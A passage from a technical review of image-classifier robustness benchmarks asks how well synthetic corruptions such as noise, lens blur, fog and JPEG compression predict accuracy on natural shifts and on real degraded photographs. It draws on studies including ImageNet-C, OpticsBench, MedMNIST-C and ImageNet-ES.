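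If the average over ImageNet-C's corruptions is a poor predictor, a different selection of corruptions might do better. Laugros and colleagues tested this by building random benchmarks from their six groups of corruptions. They varied the number of groups and the number of corruptions per group, and built 1,000 benchmarks for each combination. They then calculated the correlation, across 21 networks, between the accuracy drop on each benchmark and the drop on each of five natural datasets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

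| Groups covered | Corruptions per group | Total corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

When the number of corruptions was held at six, covering more groups raised the correlation on all five natural sets. Six corruptions from six groups did almost as well as twelve from four. Laugros and colleagues also started from benchmarks with two corruptions in each group and swapped corruptions so that some groups had more than others. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 for balanced benchmarks to 0.680 for the most uneven ones. These results lend some support to the concern that ImageNet-C gives noise too much weight.

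They then chose the 18-corruption benchmark whose corruptions overlap least within each group and named it ImageNet-Syn2Nat, for "synthetic to natural". Choosing the benchmark with the highest correlation instead would have been one obvious way to overfit to the five natural sets. ImageNet-Syn2Nat had a mean correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, which measures how often predictions flip as a picture changes slightly.

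The improvement is modest. With 21 networks, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11. Because every benchmark used the same networks, the comparison is more precise than that, but the five natural sets aren't five independent confirmations. The new benchmark also did worse on one of them, ImageNetV2, where its correlation was 0.794, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P. Laugros and colleagues don't explain this exception.

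### The same comparison with two measures

These correlations look incompatible with those of Taori and colleagues, shown alongside them in the table. The first column of numbers uses effective robustness, and the other two use the plain accuracy drop, $\mathrm{acc}_1-\mathrm{acc}_2$.

| Natural test set | Taori and colleagues, average corruption | Laugros and colleagues, ImageNet-C | Laugros and colleagues, ImageNet-Syn2Nat |
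|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | -0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | – | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The choice of measure probably accounts for much of the difference, because the accuracy drop is not independent of ordinary accuracy. Rearranging the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 gives, in percentage points,

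$$\mathrm{acc}_1-\mathrm{acc}_2\approx 20.2-0.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_1 .$$

A more accurate network therefore has a smaller drop even if it lies exactly on the line, and the same happens with corruptions. In Taori and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet-18 falls from 69.8% to 35.0% on corrupted images, a drop of about 35 points. EfficientNet-B5, also trained without a robustness method, falls from 83.1% to 60.3%, a drop of about 23. By the formula, their drops on ImageNetV2 would be about 12.5 and 11.1 points. The better classifier has the smaller drop on both tests, so a set of such networks would show a strong correlation between the two drops even if none of them had effective robustness.

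Laugros and colleagues recognise that accuracy drops are comparable only between networks with similar ordinary accuracy, and they report that their networks meet this condition. But their networks range from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, for which Taori and colleagues list ordinary accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2%. This 14-point gap is large enough that ordinary accuracy could influence both drops.

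This could also explain the exception for ImageNetV2. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 follows ordinary accuracy almost perfectly, so the benchmark that best predicts the drop may be the one whose score depends most on ordinary accuracy. Recalculating the correlations for ImageNet-Syn2Nat with effective robustness would test this explanation and show whether a balanced benchmark predicts robustness better.

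The plain drop is still useful to an engineer who wants to know which of two finished networks will lose less accuracy on new data, for whatever reason. But testing whether a training method adds robustness requires removing the effect of ordinary accuracy first. This test is the relevant one for overfitting to benchmarks, and on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet it shows that training methods mostly don't add robustness.

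The studies also differ in their networks and corruptions, so the measure may not account for the whole gap. All the networks date from 2021 or earlier, and neither collection includes CLIP or a vision transformer. The correlations may be different for current networks, whose web training data probably covers both the corruptions and many of the natural shifts.

### Does resemblance explain natural shifts too?

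Mintun and colleagues proposed that *The Many Faces of Robustness* conflicts with Taori and colleagues' study for the same reason that robustness transfers unevenly between corruptions. Under this explanation, robustness to a synthetic corruption would carry over to a real change if a network represents the two similarly, and probably not otherwise. Since the two studies used different corruptions and different natural images, they could both be right despite their opposite conclusions.

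The proposal fits the pattern of results fairly well. Renditions mainly change textures and colours, as do DeepAugment and style transfer. Video frames may share blur and compression with the training corruptions. French shopfronts and partly hidden clothes differ from the training images in content, which low-level distortions do not change. ImageNetV2 contains the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, so an augmentation has little low-level change to imitate.

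But this explanation is after the fact, and Mintun and colleagues did not test it on natural images. Their distance would need adapting first, because it requires a clean and an altered version of the same picture. Natural test sets have no such pairs, since a cartoon dog, for example, is not an altered version of a particular photograph. One substitute would be to compare average features category by category, such as those of ImageNet's dogs and ImageNet-R's dogs. However, these averages would also reflect differences in pose and background, which are hard to separate from differences in texture.

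A fair test would measure the distances first, predict which methods should help with which natural shifts, and only then look at the accuracies. Mintun and colleagues suggest searching for synthetic corruptions that are as close as possible to real ones. A benchmark built that way could better predict robustness to the conditions it imitates, but it would not show whether a method is robust to shifts in content, such as a change of country.

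## How closely do synthetic corruptions imitate cameras, weather and compression?

ImageNet-C imitates cameras and weather only roughly. Its algorithms change finished pictures, while most real faults arise earlier, before the camera has processed the image. As a result, its noise depends on brightness in the wrong way, its fog doesn't depend on distance, and its blur has a simpler shape than a real lens's. JPEG compression is the closest match, because the benchmark uses the real algorithm. More realistic simulations exist for each of these, and some rank networks differently from ImageNet-C.

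### From the scene to the file

Light from a scene first crosses the air, where fog or snow can scatter it. The lens focuses the light on the sensor, which converts it into electric charge and measures the charge at each pixel. Most sensors have a colour filter over every pixel, so each pixel records only red, green or blue. A step called demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. The camera removes noise, applies a tone curve that brightens the darker parts, and compresses the result into a file. Cameras differ in the details, and many also sharpen the picture.

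| Stage | Real degradations that arise there | Closest imitations in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Fog, falling snow | Fog, snow |
| Lens and exposure | Defocus, lens faults, movement, frost on the glass | Defocus, motion and zoom blur, frosted glass, frost |
| Sensor | Photon noise, read noise, defective pixels | Shot, Gaussian and impulse noise |
| Demosaicing and denoising | Blotchy noise, false colours, smeared texture | None |
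| Tone curve | Too much or too little contrast | Contrast, brightness |
| Resizing and compression | Lost detail, visible blocks | Pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies all its corruptions after the last of these stages. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a packaged version of the benchmark's code, takes a finished colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 255. The copy of the code in yamle, a Python library, works the same way, except that it changes the motion blur and allows other image sizes.

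The order in which blur and noise are added affects the result. In a real out-of-focus photograph, the lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays sharp until the camera's denoising smooths it. ImageNet-C blurs the finished picture, including any noise already in it. A more faithful simulation would start from raw sensor data, add each fault at the stage where it occurs, and then run the rest of the camera's processing.

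### How a sensor produces noise

The number of photons that reach a pixel varies by chance. If a pixel collects $n$ electrons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. The electronics that measure the charge add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and doesn't depend on the light. Together they give the Poisson-Gaussian model. Write $L$ for the brightness of the light on a scale from 0 to 1, $N$ for the number of electrons at full brightness, and $\sigma_r$ for the read noise in electrons. The measured brightness $z$ then has the variance

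$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\frac{L}{N}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{N^2}.$$

Suppose a pixel holds 10,000 electrons when full, its full-well capacity. Photon noise then has a standard deviation of 0.01 at full brightness and 0.001 at 1% brightness, a tenfold difference. The tone curve removes almost all of this difference. A simple curve is $y=L^{1/2.2}$, which is steep in the shadows and flatter in the highlights, so it amplifies noise most where the noise is weakest. Multiplying the noise by the slope of the curve gives

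$$\sigma_y\approx\frac{1}{2.2}\,L^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}=\frac{0.4545}{\sqrt N}\,L^{-0.045}.$$

For $N=10{,}000$, photon noise in the finished picture is 0.0056 at 1% brightness and 0.0045 at full brightness, so it is nearly independent of brightness.

ImageNet-C's shot noise is also Poisson noise, but yamle's code applies it to the finished pixel value $y$. The code draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $cy$ and divides it by $c$, which falls from 60 at the lowest severity to 3 at the highest. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{y/c}$, so it is still much stronger in bright areas. The table compares the standard deviations in thousandths of the full range, ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white. The read noise of five electrons is illustrative.

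| Brightness of the light | Photon noise before the tone curve | Photon noise after it | Photon and read noise after it | ImageNet-C shot noise, lowest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 27 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 45 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 76 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 129 |

The formula is least accurate in the top row, where the pixel collects only ten electrons and the slope of the curve changes quickly. Even so, the deepest shadows are clearly the noisiest part of a processed photograph, while ImageNet-C's shot noise is strongest in the highlights. The benchmark's Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere, so it imitates real photon noise better than its shot noise does. Real tone curves are more complicated than this one, and a camera that brightens or darkens parts of a picture separately also changes the noise in those parts.

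### Strength and grain

The benchmark's Gaussian noise is also far stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.08 even at the lowest severity, more than twelve times the photon noise calculated above. In dim light, a camera amplifies the weak signal, so fewer electrons correspond to full brightness. With 1/64 of the light, full brightness corresponds to about 156 electrons and photon noise rises to about 0.036, less than half the benchmark's mildest level.

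Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to the size of a benchmark picture can further reduce independent noise more than tenfold, because each final pixel can average more than a hundred original ones. Noise as strong as ImageNet-C's is therefore more likely in very dark scenes, or when a classifier is given a small crop of a large photograph.

Another difference is the grain. ImageNet-C draws a separate random value for every pixel and every colour channel. In a camera, demosaicing spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours. Suppose it fills in a missing green value by averaging four measured neighbours, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate has noise of $\sigma/2$ and shares a quarter of each neighbour's deviation, so its correlation with each neighbour is

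$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma\cdot\sigma/2}=0.5 .$$

Denoising then removes much of the remaining fine grain, but it can leave soft blotches and smear textures such as fur or grass. A network that has learned to ignore independent noise may still have trouble with these blotches, and it can't recover texture that the denoiser has removed. One version of ANT trains on noise correlated across small patches, which is closer to camera noise in this respect but doesn't imitate any particular camera.

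*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* includes two noise corruptions based on the Poisson-Gaussian model. One imitates low light by darkening the image before adding noise. The other imitates a high ISO setting with fixed photon noise and varying electronic noise. Both include read noise, but they too start from a finished colour image, so they leave out the effects of demosaicing and denoising.

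### The shape of lens blur

ImageNet-C's defocus blur replaces each point with a uniform disk. In yamle's code, the disk's radius is 3 pixels at the lowest severity and 10 at the highest, so the largest disk is 21 pixels wide, or 9% of the picture's width. Gaussian blur, one of the four extra corruptions, uses a soft round spot. Both are symmetrical and blur red, green and blue identically.

A real lens turns a point of light into a pattern called the point spread function. Its shape depends on the colour of the light, the distance to the object and the position in the picture. It also depends on lens faults called aberrations. Coma produces a comet-like tail, astigmatism stretches the spot in one direction, and trefoil gives it three lobes. Spherical aberration occurs because light passing through the edge and the centre of the lens focuses at different distances.

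Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark of such blurs called OpticsBench. They calculated the patterns from theory rather than measuring them on real lenses. In an ideal lens, light converges on a point in a perfectly spherical wave. They describe the deviation from that wave, in wavelengths, as a sum of standard shapes $Z_i$ called Zernike polynomials, with weights $A_i$. In simplified form, the point spread function is

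$$h(u,v)=\Big|\mathcal F\big\{P(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\sum_i A_iZ_i(x,y)}\big\}\Big|^2 ,$$

where $P$ is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside, and $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. Each choice of weights gives a different blur. They calculated a separate pattern for each colour channel, which produces coloured fringes around objects.

OpticsBench has four types of blur: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration. Each comes in five severities, matched to ImageNet-C's disk-shaped blurs by several measures of sharpness. The match isn't perfect, but the blurs in the two benchmarks differ mainly in shape.

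### Does the shape change which network does best?

Müller and colleagues ranked 70 ImageNet networks by accuracy under the disk blur and under each lens blur. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the disk blur ranking and the lens blur rankings averaged only 0.276. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs of networks on average, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings. A good score on ImageNet-C's defocus blur is therefore a weak guide to which network handles lens blur best.

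The extended study, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), found similarly weak to moderate correlations with one of the lens blurs, instead of the disk, as the reference. No single blur represents the others, and this is a bigger problem than the disk being unrealistic.

The networks trained for robustness were among the main reasons for the disagreement, because several did better on lens blur than their rank on disk blur predicted. Overfitting to disk blur would have had the opposite effect. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on OpticsBench from 33.2% to 40.8%. A ResNet-50 with a longer, more modern training recipe reached 41.0%, so better ordinary training can produce a similar gain.

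Müller and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet-100 with the lens blurs as augmentation and tested them on disk blur, which the training did not include. The table gives the gains in percentage points at the middle severity.

| Network | Mean gain on the four lens blurs | Gain on disk blur | Disk gain as a share of lens gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 22.0 | 17.7 | 80% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 78% |
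| MobileNet-v3 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 67% |
| DenseNet-161 | 29.5 | 18.5 | 63% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 47% |

Most of the gain carried over in four of the five networks, so robustness transfers between blur shapes of similar size. This is consistent with the weak rank correlation, because training on one blur can help with another even when the two blurs rank a group of existing networks differently. The reverse experiment, training on disk blurs and testing on lens blurs, would be more useful for judging methods tuned to ImageNet-C.

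### Blur from real lens designs

The blur in OpticsBench has realistic shapes, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that real blur would be smaller. They call their blur strengths an upper bound for a whole picture. Blur this strong is more plausible for a small object in a large picture, such as a distant pedestrian.

The 2025 study therefore added a second benchmark, LensCorruptions. Its blurs come from the published designs of 100 photographic lenses, chosen from 718 to cover the full range of quality. The researchers traced light through each design and calculated the blur at five distances from the centre of the picture. The blur is still simulated, but they argue that actual lenses differ from their designs only by manufacturing tolerances.

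Averaged over twelve networks on ImageNet-100, the lens designs lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 67.8%, while OpticsBench lowered it to 48.3%. The two sets also favoured different networks:

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on LensCorruptions | Accuracy on OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| Swin-v2, base | 82.9% | 71.8% | 54.9% |
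| ResNeXt-50 | 82.4% | 69.9% | 46.9% |
| ViT, large | 81.9% | 69.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 68.7% | 46.4% |

The large vision transformer ranked first of the twelve networks on OpticsBench but sixth on the lens designs. Compared with the other networks, it handled severe blur better than the moderate blur that most lenses produce. A benchmark can therefore rank the wrong network first if its blurs have the wrong strength, even if they have the right shape.

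LensCorruptions doesn't include sensor noise, a colour filter or any processing in the camera. The researchers also had to assume a pixel size for each lens, and a different choice would make the blur larger or smaller. They assumed that objects are far enough away that distance doesn't affect the blur. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a benchmark for removing lens blur, likewise places every object at infinity and leaves blur that varies with depth for later work.

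Like ImageNet-C, OpticsBench and LensCorruptions blur finished pictures. Real blur mixes light before the camera applies its tone curve. At a blurred edge between black and white, a pixel that receives half of the white side's light has a brightness of 0.5, and the tone curve from the noise example turns this into 0.73. Blurring the finished picture instead gives 0.5, which is noticeably darker.

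The error is larger for lamps and reflections. A street lamp may be many times brighter than the brightest level the sensor can record, so real defocus spreads it into a bright disk. In the finished picture the lamp's brightness is capped at white, so blurring it produces only a faint smudge.

### Fog that ignores distance

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. The standard model is

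$$I=J\,t+A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the clear picture, $I$ the foggy one, $A$ the brightness of the scattered light, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through.

ImageNet-C's fog turns out to have almost the same form. yamle's code adds a random cloud pattern $M$, multiplied by a strength $c$, and rescales the result. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, this gives

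$$I=\frac{J+cM}{1+c}=J\,t+M(1-t),\qquad t=\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

Unlike the physical model, the benchmark therefore uses the same transmission everywhere and adds a patchy cloud instead of even scattered light.

At the lowest severity, $c$ is 1.5 and 40% of the light from every part of the scene gets through. In real fog that transmits 40% of light over 100 metres, an object 10 metres away would keep 91% of its light and one 300 metres away only 6%. A dog near the camera would be clearly visible while the distant background almost disappeared, whereas in ImageNet-C both lose the same share of contrast.

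The severity levels also mix two effects. Transmission falls to 33%, 29%, 29% and 25% at levels two to five, and the clouds also become rougher from level three onwards. Levels three and four differ only in the cloud pattern, so higher error at level four is a response to patchier fog, not thicker fog. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise experiment also suggests that the exact pattern matters.

The other weather corruptions are overlays too. The snow algorithm enlarges random dots, blurs them into streaks, and adds both this layer and an upside-down copy of it to the picture. It also washes out the colours. It doesn't make nearby flakes larger than distant ones or hide any behind objects. For frost, the code pastes part of a photograph of frost over the picture. It lists six photographs but chooses randomly among only the first five. A network trained on this frost could in principle learn the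 textures of those five photographs.

*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, replaces such overlays with snow and rain that follow paths through three-dimensional space and fog that depends on distance. These effects require depth information, which ordinary photographs lack.

### What happens when corruptions follow the scene's geometry?

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* makes up for missing depth information by using another network to estimate the distance of every pixel. Its fog follows the physical model, and its motion blur is stronger for nearby objects than for distant ones. Its defocus keeps either the near or the far part of the scene sharp. The full set has twenty corruptions, including changes in lighting and viewpoint that need a complete 3D model of the scene.

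Some of the corruptions, such as motion blur, have a counterpart in ImageNet-C. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the strength of each of these to its counterpart using SSIM, a standard measure of how much of an image's structure remains.

They tested the realism of their defocus by comparing it with that of the visual effects program Adobe After Effects on 200 images. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation was lower for ImageNet-C's uniform defocus. This supports the way they simulate depth, but they compared it with another simulation rather than with real photographs. Using estimated distances probably does little harm, since errors with estimated and true distances had a correlation of 0.79 in scenes where the true distances were known.

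On the ImageNet version of the set, the methods ranked in roughly the same order as on ImageNet-C, but two differences matter for overfitting. ANT had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the 3D corruptions. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less on the 3D set. Mintun and colleagues found that ANT lost more of its gain than AugMix on corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, so two quite different tests indicate that ImageNet-C overstates ANT's robustness.

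The mix of corruptions could also explain part of this result, because the 3D set doesn't balance noise, blur and other types. The 3D corruptions also aren't entirely different from the 2D ones. The average correlation between a network's errors on a 2D corruption and on a 3D one was 0.30, compared with 0.32 for two 2D corruptions.

Training results give a better idea of what the flat corruptions miss. In one experiment, networks estimated the orientation of surfaces in the After Effects pictures. Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions lowered the error from 7.84 to 6.50, and adding the 3D versions lowered it to 4.94. The flat corruptions accounted for a little under half of the total improvement. Estimating surface orientation depends more directly on geometry than recognising objects does, so the benefit for a classifier may be smaller.

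### Compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Larger steps give smaller files and more visible damage. ImageNet-C uses actual JPEG compression, so its images have the same kind of damage as a photograph saved once at the same quality. But its quality settings, from 25 down to 7 on a scale of 100, are much lower than most people use. Many programs default to 75 or higher.

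Pictures on the web have often been compressed several times, and ImageNet-C doesn't deliberately imitate this. Suppose a pattern has strength 17. Saving it with a step size of 10 rounds it to 20, and saving it again with a step size of 7 rounds it to 21. Saving the original once with a step size of 7 would have given 14. Saving again with the same step size and blocks changes almost nothing, but resizing or cropping between saves shifts the blocks and adds new errors.

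Robustness to JPEG's blocks doesn't guarantee robustness to newer formats, which leave different traces. HEIC and AVIF use blocks of varying size, predict each block from its neighbours and smooth the boundaries, so heavy compression tends to smear detail instead of leaving a regular grid. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* covers some newer compression with two kinds of artefacts from the video format H.265, and adds a third corruption that imitates transmission errors. Learned codecs, which compress pictures with neural networks, can replace lost texture with plausible but false detail.

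The JPEG compression of the released files also affects ImageNet-C scores for other corruptions, which is why Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did so much worse on those files than on corruptions generated in memory. JPEG's rounding removes some of the fine wave patterns in the noise and exaggerates others. Most JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution in each direction, which averages colour noise over four pixels. Noise that was independent at every pixel becomes correlated, and a network trained on independent noise may not be robust to it.

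The released files are compressed after noise is added, as in a camera, so in this respect they are more realistic than the pictures in memory. But this makes it harder to tell whether a network fails because of the noise or the compression. A fair comparison needs to test every method on the same version of the pictures. LensCorruptions also stores its pictures with slight compression.

### Corruptions designed for particular instruments

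Unlike a general benchmark, which has to imitate an average camera, a benchmark for a known instrument can imitate the faults that instrument actually has. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) does this for twelve medical datasets from nine kinds of imaging, using corruptions chosen from published work on each instrument's typical faults. Microscope pictures get stain deposits and air bubbles, skin photographs get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves, and ultrasound pictures get speckle noise from scattered sound waves. All twelve datasets also get JPEG compression and pixelation.

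Some networks ranked very differently than on ImageNet-C. On average over the twelve datasets, a ResNet-50 made 32% more errors than AlexNet on the corrupted pictures, after adjusting for the difficulty of each corruption. On ImageNet-C it makes 23% fewer. The corruptions alone can't explain this reversal, because ResNet-50 was also less accurate than AlexNet on the clean medical pictures (75.4% against 78.7%). Its accuracy also fell further under corruption, by 19 points compared with 16. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets may play a part. The sets range from 546 to about 165,000 pictures, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million.

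They also used the corruptions as training augmentation, in two tests. In one, the network trained on all the corruptions it was later tested on. In the other, they left one whole category at a time out of training, such as noise, blur or colour changes. They compared both with RandAugment, a general method that applies random operations. The table gives the gain in AUC on corrupted pictures for a ResNet-18. AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

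| Dataset | RandAugment | Instrument's corruptions, category held out | Instrument's corruptions, all included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Skin lesions | 4.1 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| Blood cells | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Mean of all twelve | 3.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

Training on the instrument's own corruptions gave more than twice the gain of RandAugment, but on average almost all of that advantage disappeared when the test used a category of corruption missing from training. The held-out comparison slightly favors RandAugment because it changes brightness and contrast, which are also among the test corruptions. The larger gain is still useful to a hospital that knows its scanner's faults, if the simulated faults match the real ones.

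## Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to photographs degraded in the real world?

Gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to some degraded photographs, but usually not in full. The gains from AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination were between a third and a half as large on blurry photographs from the web as on synthetic blur. On photographs taken with deliberately poor camera settings, the combination raised accuracy by eleven points in one experiment and slightly lowered it in another. A study of street scenes in bad weather found that ImageNet-C's corruptions rank existing networks fairly well, but this doesn't show that a training method's gain carries over.

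### Ranking networks and transferring a gain

A benchmark can rank networks well even when a training method's gain on it doesn't carry over to real photographs. Suppose each of four standard networks is as accurate on synthetic corruptions as on degraded photographs. A new training method then raises each network's synthetic score by ten points but leaves its accuracy on the photographs unchanged. The synthetic scores still rank the four networks correctly, because they all rose by the same amount.

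| Network | Synthetic, standard | Synthetic, new method | Photographs, standard | Photographs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Across all eight networks, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.91, because the large differences among A, B, C and D outweigh the method's failure. Someone could rely on the benchmark to choose between A and D, but would gain nothing by adopting the new method for its benchmark score.

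Gains can also transfer between corruptions on which networks rank differently. Müller and colleagues found that networks rank quite differently on disk blur and lens blur, yet training on lens blur improved accuracy on disk blur. To find out whether a method's gain transfers, researchers need to compare the same network with and without the method. This comparison matters most for overfitting, because the gains from a method that has overfitted to a benchmark don't transfer.

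### Blurry photographs from Flickr

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compares networks on synthetic and real blur. It tests them on ImageNet-C's four blurs and on Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, collected by searching Flickr for category names together with the word "blurry". The table gives the paper's error rates in percent and the gains over the standard ResNet-50 in percentage points. All the networks are ResNet-50s except the ResNet-152.

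| Network | Clean error | Error on synthetic blur | Error on real blur | Gain on synthetic blur | Gain on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Speckle noise training | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 categories | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 6 | 3.9 |
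| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 11 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 20 | 7.0 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | -9 | -12.9 |

Every change that lowered error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. Of the 45 pairs of networks, 42 rank in the same order on both tests. In the other three pairs, the networks differ by at most 0.2 points on real blur, which is too little to matter. This is good evidence that, for blur, ImageNet-C ranks networks correctly and gains transfer at least in part. DeepAugment with AugMix has slightly higher clean error than the standard network, so better recognition of clean photographs can't explain its gain.

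The gains shrank by different amounts, however. DeepAugment kept 45% of its gain, AugMix 39% and the combination 35%, while pretraining and the larger network kept about two thirds. AugMix beat pretraining by five points on synthetic blur but by only 0.4 points on real blur, although the two have almost the same clean error. One possible reason is that AugMix's blended copies resemble motion blur, the synthetic blur on which it reduced error most (from 61% to 46%). Some of its advantage may therefore be specific to the benchmark's version of blur.

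With only 1,000 photographs, small differences are uncertain. If exactly one of two networks is right on a fifth of the photographs, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The combination's seven-point gain is clearly real, but gains of about two points could be due to chance.

The photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways other than sharpness. People may call a photograph blurry because it shows a fast-moving animal, a dark room or a deliberate artistic effect, and the set has no sharp versions of the same scenes. Some of the errors therefore have nothing to do with blur, which could partly explain why all the gains shrank. The test also has no counterpart for eleven of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, though *The Many Faces of Robustness* concludes that the benchmark is a systematic proxy for real-world robustness.

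### Photographs of a screen in a dark room

Researchers can control what changes between photographs by photographing the same picture many times. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening (aperture). Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. Its test set uses 1,000 of the pictures, photographed with 27 manual combinations of settings and five automatic exposures under each lighting condition.

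They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways, starting from the 1,000 original pictures in the validation half. In three of the six, they replaced half the training pictures with studio photographs from the validation half. The table gives percent accuracy on the same 200 categories.

| Fine-tuning pictures | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
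| The same with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half studio photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half studio photographs, with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Half studio photographs, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. The small loss could be due to chance, but the gain on ImageNet-C clearly did not carry over. This is direct evidence about transfer because the network and the original pictures were the same. But it is a limited test of the two methods, which researchers normally apply throughout training on more than a million photographs, not while fine-tuning on a thousand.

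Transfer was also poor in the other direction. Training on studio photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-C. The validation and test photographs came from the same studio, so some of the 6.2 points may reflect familiarity with that studio instead of general robustness to camera settings.

Baek and colleagues also tested a finished ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and here the gain did carry over:

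| Test photographs | Standard ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 86.3% | 87.0% | 0.7 |
| Best manual settings | 80.1% | 84.0% | 3.9 |
| All manual settings | 50.2% | 61.4% | 11.2 |
| Automatic exposure | 32.2% | 53.3% | 21.1 |

The meaning of this result depends on how the second network was trained. Baek and colleagues list it as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with about 21,000 categories, so its advantage may come partly from extra data. But they took the network from the release accompanying *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which lists pretraining and augmentation as separate changes to a ResNet-50. If Baek and colleagues listed the network incorrectly, the comparison is a better test of the two methods than the fine-tuning experiment, because the network had the full training. Retraining a ResNet-50 on ordinary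 ImageNet with and without the two methods, and testing both versions in the studio, would resolve the conflict.

### What the camera settings change

ImageNet-ES mostly tests robustness to extreme exposure. Between the darkest and the brightest settings in the test half, the shutter stays open 250 times as long, the ISO is 64 times as high, and the lens opening has about ten times the area. The recorded brightness can therefore differ by a factor of

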